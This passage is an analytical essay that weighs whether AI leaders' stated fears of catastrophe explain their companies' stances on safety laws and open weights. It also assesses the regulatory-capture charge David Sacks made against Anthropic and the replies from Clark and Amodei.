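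Musk has worried about AI since before most of his rivals ran AI companies. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause, and the same year he founded xAI. He later backed SB 1047, and xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European code. That record does not show how careful xAI is, because a leader's fear of AI clearly does not guarantee caution. In October 2025 Reid Hoffman listed four companies that he thought were trying to deploy AI safely. He left out xAI and accused unnamed labs of disregarding safety, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Hoffman had a financial interest in the comparison, since his venture capital firm has invested in Anthropic.

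Zuckerberg has been the least worried of the five. In 2017 he called people who promoted AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", and he did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. That was a real change in tone, but Meta still refused to sign the European code and funded its own super PACs.

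His beliefs and Meta's business interests both favor opposing safety legislation, so they are as hard to separate as Anthropic's reasons for supporting it. Vipra and Korinek reported a common view that Meta benefits from giving models away, because outside developers improve them and Meta can then use them in its advertising business. That gave Meta a further commercial reason to oppose rules like SB 1047.

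### Belief and position across the five companies

| Leader | Stated concern about catastrophe | Power over the company's positions | Published model weights | Company's record on frontier safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | High | High, shared with six co-founders | None | Most supportive |
| Altman (OpenAI) | High, but less prominent in 2025 | Chief executive; a nonprofit had ultimate control in 2023 | Two smaller models | Opposed at first; selective support in 2026 |
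| Hassabis (Google) | High | Runs one division | Smaller models | Mostly opposed, but signed the European code |
| Musk (xAI) | High | High | Some older models | Backed SB 1047; signed one chapter of the European code |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Lower | High | Its best models, from 2023 | Most consistently opposed |

Four of the five leaders have said AI could be catastrophic, but only one heads a company that has regularly supported these laws, so a leader's concern is not enough to make a company support them. Concern may still be necessary, since the least concerned leader runs the company most opposed to the laws, but that is a single case.

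Leaders' concern combined with their control over the company explains the labs' positions better than concern alone. Amodei and Musk are worried and have the power to act on it. Zuckerberg has that power but is less worried, while Hassabis is worried but lacks that power. Altman is an exception, because he ran OpenAI and had warned of catastrophe, yet the company opposed SB 1047 and did not endorse SB 53. If we inferred from OpenAI's positions that his fear was never very strong, the theory would fit him, but the same reasoning would make it fit any leader, so it would no longer explain why the companies differ.

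Company size loosely matches the labs' positions, since Google and Meta are much larger than Anthropic and less supportive. But it doesn't explain Anthropic's own history well, because the company's public requests became stricter while its revenue grew more than sixtyfold. A company's other businesses may also matter. Google and Meta use AI in search, advertising and social media, so they have more to fear from a precedent that lets states regulate AI. However, OpenAI had no comparable older business to protect and still resisted most of the same bills until 2026.

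Publishing open weights explains a good deal about Meta's position. Anthropic is the only one of the five companies that has published none. But OpenAI and Google have published weights only for smaller models, which laws with high computing thresholds would mostly not cover, so this gave them little reason to oppose SB 1047 or SB 53. Belief could also explain both Anthropic's private weights and its support for safety laws, since a company that fears misuse would keep its weights private and support such laws.

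Five companies are too few to choose between these explanations. If a coin toss decided whether each company had some trait, Anthropic would differ from all four rivals one time in sixteen. Anyone who considers sixteen plausible traits should therefore expect about one to set Anthropic apart by chance, even if none of them explains its position. The companies also react to one another, so they are fewer than five independent cases.

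Changes within one company are more useful evidence, because its leader and products stay roughly the same. At OpenAI, Altman went from proposing licenses to calling prior approval disastrous without saying he had become less afraid, so something other than fear must have changed his position. Anthropic kept supporting regulation while it grew rich and lost favor in Washington, so short-term interest probably doesn't explain its support, though it may plan to benefit from the rules in the longer term.

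### Sacks's charge and the replies

The best-known accusation that Anthropic has such a plan came after October 13, 2025, when Clark published the text of his conference speech as an essay. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light, except that in our case the shapes are real. He wrote that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and that he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors.

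Clark wanted the public to make demands of AI companies and the companies to listen, but he endorsed no bill. He wrote that people worried about jobs should force the companies to share economic data, and that people worried about misbehaving AI should "force us to publish details on this".

The next day, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's chief AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Nolan reported that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Musk sided with Sacks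 in one word, but he did so during Sacks's quarrel with Hoffman, so it is unclear whether he was endorsing the charge against Anthropic.

Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a longer reply on October 21, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had opposed only one provision of the president's budget bill, the moratorium, and preferred a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He said it had supported SB 53 because Congress was too slow. He also pointed out that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

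Amodei's tone was very different from Clark's. He quoted Vice President Vance with approval, listed Anthropic's government contracts and said little about catastrophe. He was answering a powerful official, and most chief executives would have done the same. But the difference means that Anthropic adjusts how much fear it expresses to suit its audience, as it did in its filing with the White House that March.

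### How much of the charge survives

Anthropic helped weaken SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 only in the last days of the session, and at first took no position on New York's bill. The claim that it was mainly responsible for state regulation is therefore wrong.

The charge of harming start-ups is also weak, because SB 53 has a revenue exemption that spares them its main duties. Amodei added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". That argument applies to companies that build on Claude but not to the few that might compete with it, for which the exemption is the better answer.

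"Fear-mongering" also doesn't describe people who expressed the same worry in 2016, when they had no product to protect. This rebuts the accusation of bad faith, but not that Anthropic benefits, since sincere fear can still be useful to a company.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. He warned that a federal regulator would become a "DMV for AI" and hold the country back against China. Americans associate the DMV, the state motor vehicle office, with long lines. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Kahn, who reported the exchange, agreed more with Amodei. He conceded that large restaurant chains comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

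The comparison makes regulation look better than it should, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Vipra and Korinek argue that the high fixed cost of training already pushes the market for the best models toward monopoly. A disclosure law adds very little to that barrier to entry. An agency that had to approve every model could add more, especially if approval took months, so Sacks's warning applies better to licensing than to anything California has passed. Vipra and Korinek also raised the worry about regulatory capture in 2023, about Altman and Pichai, who were asking for regulation at the time.

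The accusation is strongest on open weights. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, came close to matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict such models, and Google and OpenAI joined later. Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

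Amodei replied that he had never advocated a ban. He admitted that a ban would protect companies like his from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, a crackdown on training models on the outputs of better ones, and mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

All three measures would help Anthropic against its cheapest competitors. Export controls and the crackdown would mainly hurt Chinese labs. The tests would formally apply equally, but a company with private weights could respond to a bad result by adding safeguards. A company that publishes its weights might have to cancel the release, because users can remove safeguards. An exemption based on revenue would not necessarily help, since a small company can publish a very capable model.

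So a fair critic could say that Anthropic's leaders sincerely fear powerful AI that nobody controls, and that the rules this fear leads them to support would also protect their business from rivals that give such AI away. The exemptions for start-ups don't answer this criticism. Amodei's reasoning doesn't settle the matter either, because removable safeguards really are more dangerous if the model can help someone build a weapon, and fear and commercial interest would both lead to the same three requests.

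Other companies' behavior is weak evidence that Anthropic didn't stay off the letter mainly to protect its sales. Cheap open models threaten OpenAI's sales too, and Сизов reports that OpenAI's head of strategic futures said Kimi K3 endangered the economics of frontier labs. If protecting sales were the main reason to stay off the letter, OpenAI should have stayed off it as well, but it signed. Anthropic has also given up some revenue for the same cause. Amodei wrote in 2025 that it was the only frontier company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, which cost it business that its rivals were free to take.
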